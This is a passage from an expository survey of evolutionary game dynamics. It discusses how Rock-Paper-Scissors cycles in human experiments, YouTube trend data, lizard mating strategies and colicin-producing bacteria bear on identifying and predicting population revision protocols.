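### Why cycles rarely identify the protocol

Near an interior equilibrium, different dynamics can produce the same pattern of rotation. When η is small, the linear approximation of the logit dynamic is that of the replicator dynamic divided by η, plus a uniform pull toward the rest point. The two therefore have almost the same eigenvectors, which determine how the strategies' shares rise and fall relative to one another. Their eigenvalues differ, so a test has to use the speed of the motion or whether it grows or fades. Larger cycles can be just as ambiguous, since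 Biggar and Papadimitriou proved that the best response and replicator dynamics have the same stable sequences of play.

In *Eigenmanifold in Game* (2026), Wang, Yao and colleagues reanalyze experiments in which people choose a location or a price from a continuous range. They divide the range into 10 to 100 intervals, measure the average rotation for each pair of intervals, and compare it with patterns calculated from the replicator dynamic. The patterns are jointly significant in all 60 tests. The p-values probably overstate the evidence, because with 100 intervals the regression treats 4,950 pairs from the same few groups as independent observations. The result also doesn't favor the replicator dynamic over other dynamics, since earlier comparisons found no significant difference between their predicted patterns.

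Experimenters can also change an equilibrium's stability on purpose. *Human game experiment to verify the equilibrium selection controlled by design* (Wang, Shan and colleagues, 2024) used a five-strategy game in which three strategies form a version of Rock-Paper-Scissors that pays 2 for a win and 0 otherwise. Groups of five students played 360 rounds per session and saw the group's choices after each round. A computer added rewards and taxes that changed the stability of the Rock-Paper-Scissors equilibrium without moving it. Cycles persisted in the three treatments designed to keep that equilibrium stable. In the other two treatments, cycles vanished as play moved to an equilibrium between the remaining strategies. The evidence is limited because the same 30 students played all 40 sessions and the results appear as graphs without statistical tests.

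Individual data can distinguish rules that lead to the same population path. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs* (2026) uses an automated search to find interpretable models of how people and language models choose. The human data are 129,087 Rock-Paper-Scissors choices by 411 people, with payoffs of 3 for a win, 0 for a tie and −1 for a loss. The opponents were computer programs, so the fitted rules would yield a mean dynamic only if people responded to one another as they did to the programs.

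### Predicting paths under new payoffs

Researchers can also predict a population's path without identifying its protocol. Wang and colleagues do this by learning the metric of a Riemannian dynamic from past behavior. They trained their method on simulated replicator paths in Rock-Paper-Scissors, then tested it with the winning relations reversed. Its typical error over a whole path was 0.021, compared with 0.141 for the best competing method.

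They also used YouTube's trending lists from ten countries on 122 dates, with videos sorted into 15 categories. Trained on data from three to nine countries, the method predicted the others more accurately than competing methods did. But the data contain no payoffs, so the researchers constructed them from user engagement. The categories' shares also depend on what viewers watch and what YouTube promotes, so accurate predictions are weak evidence of how creators revise their choices. The researchers also assumed that interior rest points are exact Nash equilibria, which rules out the persistent noise that fits the continuous-time experiments.

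### Lizards and bacteria

In side-blotched lizards, three male mating strategies beat one another in a cycle. Orange-throated males hold large territories and displace blue-throated males, who guard their mates. Yellow-throated males sneak into orange territories to mate, but blue males keep them out. *Multi-strategy evolutionary games* describes a study that followed the three types from 1990 to 1995, estimated a payoff matrix from the field data and predicted oscillating frequencies. Six years is long enough to show the order in which the types rise and fall, but too short to distinguish a closed orbit from a slow spiral or from a stable equilibrium that chance events keep disturbing.

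Some strains of the bacterium *Escherichia coli* produce colicin, a toxin that kills sensitive strains. A resistant strain outgrows the producer because making the toxin slows growth, and the sensitive strain outgrows the resistant one because resistance also slows growth. *Multi-strategy evolutionary games* describes an experiment in which all three strains coexisted when they interacted and spread only locally, but a single strain took over when the researchers let them mix widely.

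The equations in the earlier sections assume a well-mixed population, in which everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else. In such a population, a strain that becomes rare is rare everywhere, so chance can eliminate it, and a second strain then dies out too. With local interaction, different places can be at different stages of the cycle. The strains then displace one another from place to place, and one that dies out in one patch can return from a neighboring patch.
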